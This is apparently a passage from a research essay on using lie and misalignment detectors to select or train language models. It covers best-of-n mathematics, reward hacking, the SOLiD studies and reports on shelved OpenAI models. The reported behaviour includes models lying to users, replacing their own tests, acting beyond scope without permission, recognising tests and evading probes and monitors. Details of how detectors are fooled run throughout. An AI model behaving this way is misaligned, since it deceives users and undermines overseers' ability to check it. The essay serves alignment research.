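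MacDermott also gives an analogy in which two people each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster that announces both the sentence and the prize. Goodhart's law affects Bob's test but not Alice's, because the first person to walk past the poster gets a chatbot to translate the sentence, and is no more likely than any other passer-by to speak French.

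Alice's method costs more because only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train an average of about 5.6 models (1/0.18) to get one that passes. Developers can afford this for small models. But if each training run cost $10 billion, as in a hypothetical from a published reply to MacDermott, a passing model would cost an average of $56 billion. A developer who could afford only three runs would have a 55% chance of getting no passing model, and would then have to release one that failed or nothing at all.

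The 50% also depends on fairly optimistic assumptions. MacDermott calculates that if only 1% of ideas give an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Nobody knows the real base rate, and the likelihood ratio is hard to measure because a developer would need misaligned models that resemble the ones nobody has caught yet.

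When a model fails, developers look for the reason and change the training, so earlier scores guide later attempts. MacDermott accepts that this makes real validation less random, but argues that it is still much closer to random sampling than to training on the score.

Suppose the engineers' changes only remove the symptoms the test can detect, until half of misaligned models pass. The base rate of aligned models is still 10%, so the chance that a passing model is aligned falls to about 17% (0.09/0.54). Meanwhile, the share of all models that pass triples from 18% to 54%, and the developer needs fewer than two attempts per pass on average. This would look like progress, and real progress could produce the same pass rate. If the changes had instead raised the base rate to 55% and the test had stayed as accurate as before, 54% of models would pass and 92% of those would be aligned. The developer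 can't tell from the pass rate alone which of these has happened.

This ambiguity is central to a disagreement about iterating against detectors. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* recommends building detectors that are robust and cheap enough for developers to iterate against, so that they can study how to prevent or remove misalignment. A commenter asked how iterating differs from optimising. One difference is that engineers make far fewer changes than a training algorithm does and can consider whether each change should affect the model's goals or only its score, though this helps only if they actually do so. Another participant in these debates objected that developers mostly won't know whether they have made progress or trained away the detector's signal.

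### Correlated attempts

MacDermott's calculation also treats each idea's chance of success as independent of the others. A commenter doubted this because many ideas will work if alignment turns out to be easy, and almost none will if it turns out to be hard.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that half of the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. On average, 10% of ideas still work, and if the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps training until a model passes will eventually get a pass in either case. That model has a 90% chance of being aligned if half of the ideas work and no chance if none do, so the overall chance of ending with an aligned model is only 18% (20% × 90%). If there is instead a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none do, the overall chance is 10%, and discarding failures is no better than the penalty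 in MacDermott's example.

The number of failures before a pass is therefore evidence about the model that passed. Under the 20% and 80% assumption, a model that passes after four failures has about a 10% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% for one that passes on the first attempt. More generally, according to the published reply, each failure should lower the developer's estimate of the base rate if the test is any good. A developer who announces only the final pass leaves out the number of failures.

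Setting a limit on attempts in advance would help. If the developer stops after three models, a passing model has about a 40% chance of being aligned. But there is a 61% chance that none of the three passes, and the developer would have to stop even then.

Successive models at one company are probably strongly correlated, because the same people design them, usually with much of the same data and code. According to the reply, different runs would probably look almost identical to an outsider.

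### Whether testing and training differ in kind

MacDermott concludes that training with a misalignment detector is doomed but validating with one is a good idea, because the two uses are qualitatively different. The published reply disputes this on the grounds that the odds formula holds for any training process, and that training affects both of its terms, the odds before the test and the likelihood ratio. A penalty may make the test less informative but also produce more aligned models, so what matters is the product of the two terms.

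In MacDermott's example, suppose the penalty lowers the test's likelihood ratio from 9 to 1, which makes the test useless. If the penalty also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%, the developer still breaks even, and if it raises the share further, the developer comes out ahead. MacDermott's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that the penalty hardly changes this share.

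The reply gives reasons why the share might change. A weak model early in training may be unable to get around the test, so pressure to pass could shape its goals before they become hard to change. The same pressure on a capable model might only teach it to fake a pass. Whether training reaches a misaligned model that passes also depends on more than how close that model is, because the rest of the training objective may favour or oppose it much more strongly than the penalty does. The reply offers no experiment to show how often any of this happens.

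OpenAI's penalty on written reasoning seems to have reduced cheating but also caused the monitor to miss nearly all the cheating that remained. This was somewhat useful for a developer who cared only about the amount of cheating, but much worse for one who needed the monitor to judge the finished model.

The reply seems right that the difference is one of degree in practice. Many procedures fall between a penalty in the loss and a single test at the end, such as letting staff adjust their methods until the detector's score improves. But MacDermott's pure case, with independent attempts and a fixed procedure, has a guarantee that a penalty lacks, and the mathematics of choosing the best of several models makes that guarantee precise.

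### The mathematics of best-of-n

Instead of setting a pass mark, a developer can train n models independently by the same procedure and keep the one that the detector scores best. To measure how much pressure this applies, let u be a model's rank among all the models that the procedure could produce, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. For a randomly chosen model, every value of u is equally likely. For the best of n, the probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n−1 models must all rank below it. The KL divergence between the two distributions is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the chosen models. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, so

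KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Ahmad Beirami and colleagues showed in 2024 that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is in general an upper bound. Ties between scores reduce the divergence, since a choice among tied candidates doesn't depend on the score.

The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also never greater than n, so selection can't make any type of model more than n times as likely as it was before. If one model in 1,000 has a dangerous flaw that the detector can't see, choosing the best of 16 raises the chance of getting such a model to at most 1.6%. MacDermott's procedure keeps 18% of models, so it can't make any type more than 5.6 times as likely. A training penalty has no such cap, and it can turn a behaviour that was very rare in the starting model into one that the trained model shows almost every time.

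A cap on harm doesn't ensure any benefit. That depends on the detector's errors. Take again the simple case in which the score M is the sum of the true quality G and an independent error ξ. If both follow normal distributions and M and G are measured from their averages, the expected true quality of a model with score m is

E[G | M = m] = m · σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ξ²)

where σ_G² and σ_ξ² are the variances of the quality and the error. With equal variances, half of any advantage in score is real. The fraction stays the same however high the score is, so training more candidates always helps, though more and more slowly.

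This no longer holds when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose that in one model out of 50, the activations have by chance shifted so that a probe classifies everything as innocent. That model gets the best score, whatever its true quality. The table gives the expected gain in true quality with and without this shift, in standard deviations of G and with otherwise equal variances.

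| Models trained | Maximum KL (nats) | Gain with normal errors | Gain with the quirk | Chance that the chosen model has the quirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 8% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 28% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.77 | 0.24 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.29 | about 0 | nearly 100% |

With the quirk, a developer who trains 100 models does worse than one who trains four, even though the detector is equally accurate in both cases and its scores look better with 100 models.

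A pass mark is safer here than a ranking. If the developer accepts any model in the top 18% of scores, about 11% of accepted models have the quirk, compared with 28% when the developer picks the best-scoring of 16 models. The two methods apply similar selection pressure as measured by KL divergence (1.71 nats for the pass mark and 1.84 for the ranking). The difference arises because ranking selects the most extreme score, where an error is most likely, while a pass mark treats all scores that meet it alike.

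It is hard to tell in advance which kind of errors a detector makes. A validation set of a few hundred cases may contain no extreme errors. The problem is worse for detectors that score whole models, because few developers have even 50 comparable models to examine.

### Overoptimisation curves

Most of the measurements concern a different choice, among many answers by one model. The standard reference is still the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised answers against learned imitations of a "true" reward model, either by choosing the best of n or by reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the results fitted two simple curves:

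best of n: true score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how useful the imitation is at the start, and β describes how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), after which more optimisation makes the answers worse. Larger imitations generally gave better curves.

Developers can't simply apply these curves to choosing a model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested values of n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, while a company might compare a dozen versions of a model. They also warned against using KL to compare selection with reinforcement learning, which moved much further from the starting model to achieve a similar gain. The same number of nats therefore doesn't mean the same pressure on a detector under both methods.

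In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found that true quality also rises and then falls in methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. Also in 2024, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved that if a reward model has heavy-tailed errors, a language model can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no gain in real quality while its KL divergence from the starting model stays small, so a KL penalty does not prevent this. The tails of the existing reward models they examined looked light. In 2025, Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that choosing the best of n answers with an imperfect reward model can give worse results once n is too large, and proposed a more cautious selection rule that avoids this.

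The far end of these curves probably matters little in practice for a developer who compares a handful of models. The pressure is small when n is 4 or 16, even in the example with the quirk, but it grows if the developer selects repeatedly.

### Repeated rounds

Most developers keep the best version of a model, train it further, test the resulting models and keep the best again. Any property that helped the chosen model pass, good or bad, is then present in all the candidates of the next round.

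As a result, the caps multiply. Suppose a developer trains four variants of the current model in each of ten rounds and keeps the one with the best score. Selection in one round can make a type of model at most four times as likely. Over ten rounds the cap is 4¹⁰, about a million, and the KL divergence can reach 6.4 nats. If the developer instead trained four separate lines of models for ten rounds each and selected only once, at the end, the amount of training would be the same but the caps would be 4 and 0.64 nats.

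Selecting in every round makes evasion much more likely than selecting once at the end when evasion takes several steps. Suppose that a flaw becomes invisible to the detector after three small changes that must occur in order. Each has a 10% chance of arising by accident in one round of training a model, persists afterward, and improves the score a little. Without selection, a line of models has a 7% chance of having all three changes after ten rounds. If the developer trains four such lines and picks the highest-scoring model at the end, the chance rises to 25%. If the developer instead trains four versions in every round and continues from the highest-scoring one, the chance is 73%.

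Evolution works this way. Selection preserves each partial step, so a combination that would almost never arise at once can build up gradually, without any model planning it or any engineer intending it. One forum contributor imagines a robot that repeatedly removes the people with the most activity in the amygdala, the part of the brain the contributor associates with anger. The population becomes calmer for a while, but eventually anger evolves to depend on another part of the brain, where the robot doesn't look. If the robot selected only once, amygdala activity would still be a faithful measure of anger at that point. The contributor proposes using interpretability in training only at the very end, with no further training for capabilities afterwards.

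Real improvements build up in the same way. Three small changes that make a model more honest, and that the detector rewards equally, would also reach 73% in the calculation above. Repeated selection is therefore bad only to the extent that changes that fool the detector are easier to find than changes that fix the behaviour. A developer can't tell from the detector's scores which kind is easier to find, because the scores improve in both cases. The contributor's rule is also hard to follow, since companies rarely stop training and usually reuse one model's data and methods in the next.

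### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI discarded a major model because of its test results. The tests measured behaviour rather than activations, but the maths of selecting models is the same for any test.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the newer model as better at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive, as it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse on "scope authorization", because it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. *OpenAI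 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the assessment quoted in its title. According to Zeff, the company would concentrate on the safety of future models instead of releasing this one.

Both failures involve model behaviour that a person can check. Redwood Research argues that evidence from a model's internals alone would rarely persuade a company to take a step this costly. It says a suspicious reading from a deception probe needs support from behaviour that people can understand. If so, an activation detector may affect such decisions mostly by showing testers which behaviour to examine.

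OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the highlights of the model's system card, which compare it with GPT-6 Astra and not with the shelved model. GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. A model that recognises tests may behave well only during them, which would raise the share of misaligned models that pass even if nobody had selected on the results.

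OpenAI has published a little about which tests it used again. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test of deception in coding and one with a broken search tool under the heading of deceptive interactions with users. OpenAI (2026) notes in a change log entry dated September 22, six days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. A test called "Blocker Deception" appears in both OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from October 7, and its later *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The shared name doesn't establish that the tasks were identical, or that this was one of the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

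OpenAI paused some of its largest training runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it reports that it strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. On August 28 it restarted one of the runs it had held back, a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that models must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally. Both measures predate the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so neither is a response to its failure.

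These facts don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a further-trained GPT-6.1 Astra or a separate model, or how many candidates OpenAI tested in between. The value of GPT-6.2 Astra's test results depends on both. A separate model that passed on the first attempt would be close to MacDermott's independent draw, but a model that engineers adjusted until it passed the same tests would be closer to the repeated rounds.

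A smaller repair to GPT-6.2 Astra, concerning biological misuse rather than alignment, is better documented. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment that began on October 26. One benchmark tested whether the model would refuse to help users evade screening. With the external safety filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the same benchmark. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The perfect score shows that OpenAI fixed the failure SecureBio found. It is weaker evidence about other dangerous requests, because OpenAI had learned of the problem from that benchmark. A new set of requests would better test how far the repair extends.

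## Labelling preference data with a lie detector

Besides helping to choose among finished models, a lie detector can change what a model learns, for example through the preference data used in training. Labellers compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the labellers believe convincing lies and prefer the answers that contain them, the main model learns to write such answers.

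Careful labelling would prevent this, but it is expensive. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Cundy estimates that checking one transcript from a coding agent in detail could cost thousands of dollars. A labeller who can't check the answers may well prefer a dishonest one, because a model that lies can claim to have solved a problem it can't solve.

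### Scalable oversight via lie detectors

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a way to use careful labellers only where a lie seems likely. They call it scalable oversight via lie detectors, or SOLiD. It has five steps:

1. Careful labellers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the developer fits a probe to the starting model's activations on those answers.
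2. The probe scores every answer in a much larger set.
3. Answers that score above a threshold go to careful labellers, who recognise lies. The rest go to cheap labellers, who don't.
4. The labellers' judgements determine which answer in each pair counts as the better one.
5. The developer trains the model on these preferences.

The detector isn't used after step 3. During reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the reward model, so it doesn't depend directly on the trained model's activations. But the model still has an incentive to lie, because the cheap labellers prefer a lie that the detector misses to the truth. Cundy and Gleave wanted to know whether training would make a model honest or teach it to tell lies that the detector misses.

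DolusChat, the dataset built for this work, contains 65,000 artificial conversations written by leading language models of the time. Each has background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer reports the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that use of the app has grown by 12%.

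The researchers used 5% of the examples to build the detector, a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They kept another 5% for the final tests and used the remaining 58,500 as preference data. The probe had an AUROC of 0.993. By moving its threshold, they could vary the true positive rate and see how that affected the trained model. The true positive rate was about 90% at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 70% at 0.1%.

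No people labelled the preference data. Instead, a formula gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1 point, and turned the difference into a probability:

P(lie beats truth) = 1 / (1 + e^−(lie's points − truth's points))

An undetected lie is one point ahead of the truth, so it wins 73% of the time. A detected lie is two points behind and wins 12% of the time. (The paper's text gives 5% for detected lies, but its own formula gives 12%.)

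### The break-even point

How many lies must the detector catch before lying stops paying? If it catches a share t of them, a lie beats the truth with an average probability of

0.73 × (1 − t) + 0.12 × t

which falls below one half once t exceeds about 38%. This calculation is only an illustration, because reinforcement learning maximises a reward model's score and not the share of comparisons won. Points give a similar answer, though. The average lie earns 2 − 3t points, which is less than the truth's 1 point once t exceeds a third.

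The same reasoning shows why a developer might want the detector. Cundy and Gleave consider a set of 120,000 answers, 10% of which are lies, and a detector built from 300 lies that catches 80% of lies with 5% false positives. The developer would need 3,000 careful labels to find the 300 lies and another 15,000 to check the answers that the detector flags. Spreading those 18,000 labels at random would catch only 15% of the lies, so the model would still benefit from lying.

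By this calculation, a detector that catches 57% of lies should make honesty the better choice, but the results on 100 test prompts were very different. The third column below gives the values calculated with the formula above, and the last gives the measured results.

| Training method | Lies the detector catches | Comparisons a lie wins on average | Trained model's answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
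| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The average is misleading because the trained model may not tell the same mixture of lies as the dataset contains. A model that tries out many answers can shift towards the lies that the detector misses, and each of those wins 73% of the time, however many other lies the detector catches. A better detector makes such lies rarer and harder to find, but the model is still rewarded just as much for telling one.

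Training can exploit the probe's errors. The probe recognised lies in unfamiliar styles, and even in Russian, but it also relied somewhat on wording. After GRPO training, some false answers that were evasive or partly true got very low scores. This is semantic evasion, in which the model produces text that the detector would already have misjudged before training. Cundy and Gleave's main measurements could detect only this kind of evasion, because they ran the detector on the starting model's activations.

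Some of the evasion was only partial. Nearly all the answers from the model in the table's first row scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies, but it would also have flagged more truthful answers as lies.

### Exploration

With GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, the model here writes eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them all. If one lie scores better than the rest, training makes similar lies more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains on the labelled pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Researchers call this off-policy training because the model learns from existing text rather than its own attempts.

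With GRPO, models abruptly became overwhelmingly deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and in some runs over 85% of answers were deceptive. With DPO, which started from the same preference data, deception rose gradually as detection got worse and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO can learn that lies are preferred more often in general, but has trouble learning which features help a lie escape detection, because it trains on only one lie per prompt.

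The starting model already lied on about 22% of the prompts, so a DPO model that lies less than 25% of the time has not necessarily become more honest. Off-policy methods such as DPO also tend to produce less capable models, so a developer may have to give up some performance to get this protection.

### True positive rate and KL penalty

Beyond the break-even point, a higher true positive rate seems to help mainly because the reward model sees fewer undetected lies, so it has less chance to learn what distinguishes a lie that escapes detection. With 58,500 pairs, a detector that catches 57% of lies misses about 25,000, and one that catches 95% misses about 2,900.

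Cundy and Gleave tested this idea with a stronger reward model that learned from the actual points instead of noisy preferences. As expected, it exploited the detector's errors more effectively, and GRPO needed a higher true positive rate to produce an honest model. But this doesn't explain the whole effect. As the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of lies missed by the detector that this reward model identified rose only from about 35% to 55%, while the trained model's deception rate rose from about 25% to 90%.

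The strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the model's outputs close to those of a reference model, also affected how often the model lied. The reference was the starting model after supervised training on the preferred answers, and it rarely lied. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of the GRPO-trained model's answers were undetected lies under a weak penalty, while a strong penalty cut the deception rate to as little as 25%. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the penalty's strength made much less difference.

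A KL penalty acts directly on semantic evasion because it penalizes changes in the text, where this evasion shows up. However, the protection depends on the reference model being honest, and a strong penalty also limits what else the model can learn. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models have been using increasingly weak KL penalties. The answers were varied and fluent at their default penalty, but at the weakest one they tested, the answers all followed one odd template, which a reader would probably notice.

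A developer who wants fewer false positives can therefore cause a lot of harm by accident. Lowering this detector's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the share of lies it catches from about 90% to 70%, and the GRPO results became much worse at about that 70% level.

### Larger models

The 2025 study trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with GRPO and found no clear trend with size. A trend in either direction was plausible, because detectors worked slightly better on larger models, but larger reward models can learn the detector's weaknesses from fewer examples.

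In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about equally far from its reference model. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion.

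A lie counts as undetected here if the probe scored it at 0.999 or below. The researchers applied this cutoff to every model, whatever threshold they had used in training, so that they could compare all models in the same way. The 14% is therefore not the share of answers that would escape the more sensitive training threshold. They ran the largest model only once at each setting. The downward trend for Llama was robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, even without the largest model. For Qwen, the trend was clear at 90% and 99%, but not at 70% or below.

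The trend is encouraging, but the larger models were also more honest before any of this training. The smallest models gave deceptive answers to around 80% of prompts and the largest to fewer than 20%, partly because small models make things up. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the reference model's deception predicted a trained model's undetected deception about as strongly as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. With detectors that caught 80% of lies or fewer, that preference grew with model size. The larger models still ended up more honest, and this seems to be partly because they began that way.

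When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, training reduced the larger models' undetected deception to below that of their reference models.

In the follow-up, deception also changed more gradually with detection than in the 2025 study, so the abrupt change near 70% probably depends on the details of training. The 2025 figures for deception may also be too low. Both studies used GPT-4o to judge whether answers were deceptive, but the follow-up's instructions put more emphasis on lies of omission. GPT-4o classed 57.5% of one trained model's answers as deceptive under the old instructions and 74% under the new ones. A person checked the 33 disputed answers without seeing either verdict and agreed with the newer verdict on 28 of them. The trained model often left things out or played them down, so training favoured the kind of lie that GPT-4o tended to miss under the old instructions.

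### Removing the careful labellers

A variant called SOLiD-Defer sends nothing to careful labellers once the detector exists. It gives every flagged answer −1 point, even if the answer is true. Cundy and Gleave calculated that this would save 48,600 careful labels with the original dataset and a detector that catches 80% of lies. In their early tests, it worked about as well as the full method at moderate true positive rates, but deception rose again when the rate was above 90%, possibly because false positives gave the reward model extra information about the detector.

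Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce that rise. In their runs, the two versions gave similar results, with roughly 10 to 20% undetected deception once the detector caught at least 90% of lies. The versions differ only in how they treat truthful answers that the detector wrongly flags, and there were few of these. Surprisingly, the cheap version still matched the full one for an 8-billion-parameter model when the detector wrongly flagged about half of truthful answers.

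The labelling formula may partly explain why the cheap version held up, though the researchers did not establish the reason. If the detector flags both answers in a pair, each wins half the time. In an illustrative case where the detector catches 99% of lies and wrongly flags half of truthful answers, with independent errors, a lie would win about 31% of comparisons. That is much more than the 13% under the full method, but truthful answers would still win most of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend the cheap version only when false positives are rare.

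### Changes in the data

The results so far mostly come from detectors trained on the same kind of conversation as the preference data. A developer who has no labelled lies for the task may have to use a detector trained on other data. The follow-up tested detectors trained on MASK, a set of 1,000 examples in which a model is under pressure to lie, and on 612 simple true and false statements. Undetected deception stayed close to its level with the original detector, but false positives rose sharply.

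At a true positive rate of 90%, the original detector flagged 0.3% of truthful answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. The borrowed detectors flagged 3.7 to 14% for Llama and 43 to 67% for Qwen. For every 10,000 truthful Qwen answers, careful labellers would have to read at least 4,300 instead of 190, which removes most of the benefit of using a detector.

The source of the text can also matter. DolusChat's answers came from other, more capable models. The researchers replaced them with answers from the model in training but kept the old detector. At high true positive rates, the detector then flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers. Training the detector on the model's own answers largely fixed this. The researchers also refitted the probe to the activations of trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and undetected deception hardly changed. This suggests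 the favourable results didn't depend on reading the starting model's activations.

DolusChat remains an easy test in some respects. Every comparison pairs a truthful answer with a lie, whereas real labellers also compare two honest answers of different quality. Anyone who reads the background facts can spot the lies, so another language model could catch them without a probe. Neither study covers reasoning models or lies that depend on information outside the conversation.

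The most worrying result is that the detector missed most of the lies the models told without being instructed to. To collect deceptive answers from the models themselves, Hollinsworth and colleagues usually instructed them to deceive, and the detector recognised those lies almost perfectly. When the models lied without instruction, it flagged only 9% of the lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers caution that these uninstructed lies were subtle, and that some revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so a few may barely count as lies.

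Still, spontaneous lies are the kind developers most need to catch, and both rates are far below the 38% break-even point. If the simulated labellers had judged only spontaneous lies, and the detector had flagged 9% of them, the labellers would have preferred the lie to the truth about 68% of the time. The preference data would then have rewarded lying even in a model that did not search for the detector's weaknesses.

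## Penalising or dropping flagged attempts during reinforcement learning

Under SOLiD, the detector influences the model only through preference labels. A developer can also run a detector on every attempt during reinforcement learning and either lower a flagged attempt's reward (a penalty) or leave it out of the update (screening). The most detailed evidence on these two methods comes from one line of experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The first results, in December 2025, were encouraging, but those of a larger study by the same researchers in November 2026 were much less so.

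### The December 2025 benchmark

Wong and colleagues used an early version of the coding task described above, with medium and hard LeetCode problems. Each prompt named the function that would test the solution, run_tests(), but didn't mention that the model could replace it with its own. A response counted as a hack if it passed its own tests but failed the real ones.

Before training, the model replaced the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. In every run without a monitor, it found the loophole, usually after 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it hacked 79% of the time on test problems, and another 14% of the time it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

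The researchers then added five monitors. One used perfect labels from running the real tests. Two others simulated 90% and 70% accuracy by flipping some of those labels at random. The last two, a linear probe and a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) acting as a judge, were more realistic. In the runs with a penalty, a flag subtracted 3.0 from the reward, as much as a correct solution earned. The researchers ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which mainly determine the order of the training problems.

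Although only 80% of the probe's verdicts during training were right, the models trained with the penalty hacked 0% of the time. No run contained more than 3 hacks in roughly 51,000 attempts. With the simulated monitor that had 90% accuracy, the average hacking rate was 15%. The researchers suggested that the probe might respond to precursors of hacking, and so discourage the behaviour before it fully formed.

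Chance could also explain the difference, and three runs per condition are too few to show that the probe was better. Hacking broke out in only one of the three runs with the simulated monitor, and that run produced the 15% average. A penalty that fails in a third of runs would still succeed three times in a row about 30% of the time.

### Penalties and screening compared

A penalty usually gives a caught hack a negative advantage, so training makes the hack less likely. Dropping a caught hack only removes its reward and doesn't teach the model to avoid it. In both cases, training reinforces any hack the detector misses.

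In the December runs, penalties suppressed hacking better than screening did. With perfect labels, the penalty kept hacking at about 0%, while under screening it was 0.9% and slowly rising. Across all the monitors, four screening runs ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with one penalty run.

Penalties hurt coding ability more than screening did, though. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This makes sense, because screening only discards an honest attempt that is falsely flagged, whereas a penalty makes every part of that attempt less likely, including the good code.

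Screening can also fail when the monitor flags too much. In one run with the judge, the average response grew to over 1,000 tokens. The judge was unreliable on long responses and began to flag nearly all of them. The few attempts left in the update were almost all hacks the judge had missed, and training reinforced them.

The November study also found that screening failed in four of ten runs even with perfect labels. The labels covered only full hacks, in which the model replaced the tests and had no correct solution. Attempts that replaced the tests and also solved the problem stayed in the update and earned the full reward. Failed attempts to replace the tests also stayed in, but earned little. Replacing the tests became more common among the remaining attempts, and hacking increased with it. At this failure rate, three runs would all succeed about 22% of the time, so it isn't surprising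 that the three runs in December had no breakout.

### Ten runs and less convenient monitors

For the November study, Wong and colleagues extended training on the coding task to 400 steps, ran every condition with ten seeds, and added two tasks, medical advice and short biographies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version with only coding and medical advice, still reported favourable results. Its best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

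With the new monitors, models still hacked in most coding runs that used a penalty. The study counts a run as hacking if, at some step, hacks outnumber correct solutions, or if correct solutions fall below half their original rate. Models trained with the judge were only slightly better at coding than before training, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse.

Several things had changed since December:

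| | December 2025 | November 2026 | Did the researchers test its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's training examples | Hacks of this kind and two similar ones | General examples of deception | Yes |
| Probe's design | Linear | Small neural network that weights tokens by relevance | Only in early trials |
| Judge's instructions | Listed replacing the tests as an example of hacking | Described reward hacking in general terms | No |
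| Runs per condition | 3 | 10 | No |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 | Only by extending runs on easy problems to 800 |

The probe's training examples probably matter most. To test this, the researchers built an in-domain probe from outputs of the first three runs that had hacked without a monitor. They then applied a penalty from this probe in repeats of those three runs and in runs with the seven other seeds. None of the three repeats hacked, and the probe suppressed hacking on the other seeds too. On those seeds, however, its scores for the same text fell during training. This representation drift, whose cause is disputed, was about as large as with the general deception probe.

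The comparison isn't entirely clean because, according to an appendix, the in-domain runs used easier problems, some of which had also supplied the probe's training examples. Easier problems reduce hacking by themselves, so they may have contributed to the result.

Longer training probably isn't the main cause of the worse results. In the November runs with the deception probe, the model learned to evade the probe within the first 200 steps, which is the full length of a December run.

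Training an in-domain probe requires labelled examples of the hack, and a developer who has those can often repair the tests instead. The probe is more useful if the loophole is hard to close or the hack takes many forms.

A separate experiment suggests that general training data can sometimes be enough to build a useful detector. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used a similar coding task in which the model could rewrite its tests. They wrote pairs of sentences unrelated to code, with one sentence in each pair describing an illegitimate shortcut, and used the average difference in activations between the two as a "shortcut" direction. During training, they reduced the reward of any attempt that lay further along this direction than its group's average. After 200 steps, Qwen3-4B's hacking rate was 18.1%, compared with 79.0% without the intervention, and its success rate on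 LeetCode problems rose from 11.5% to 20.1%.

(Wu and Tang write that they read the activations at the last token of the prompt. That would give every attempt at a problem the same score and cancel the penalty, so they presumably mean the last token of the response.)

In Wu and Tang's other models, a direction for deception tracked hacking much less closely than the shortcut direction did. Wong and colleagues' general probe was trained to detect deception, so the choice of concept may explain some of its failure. But a hacking rate of 18% is still high. Wu and Tang checked that ordinary training left the shortcut direction intact, but they didn't report the same check for models trained with the penalty, where evasion would be most likely.

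### The expected reward for hacking

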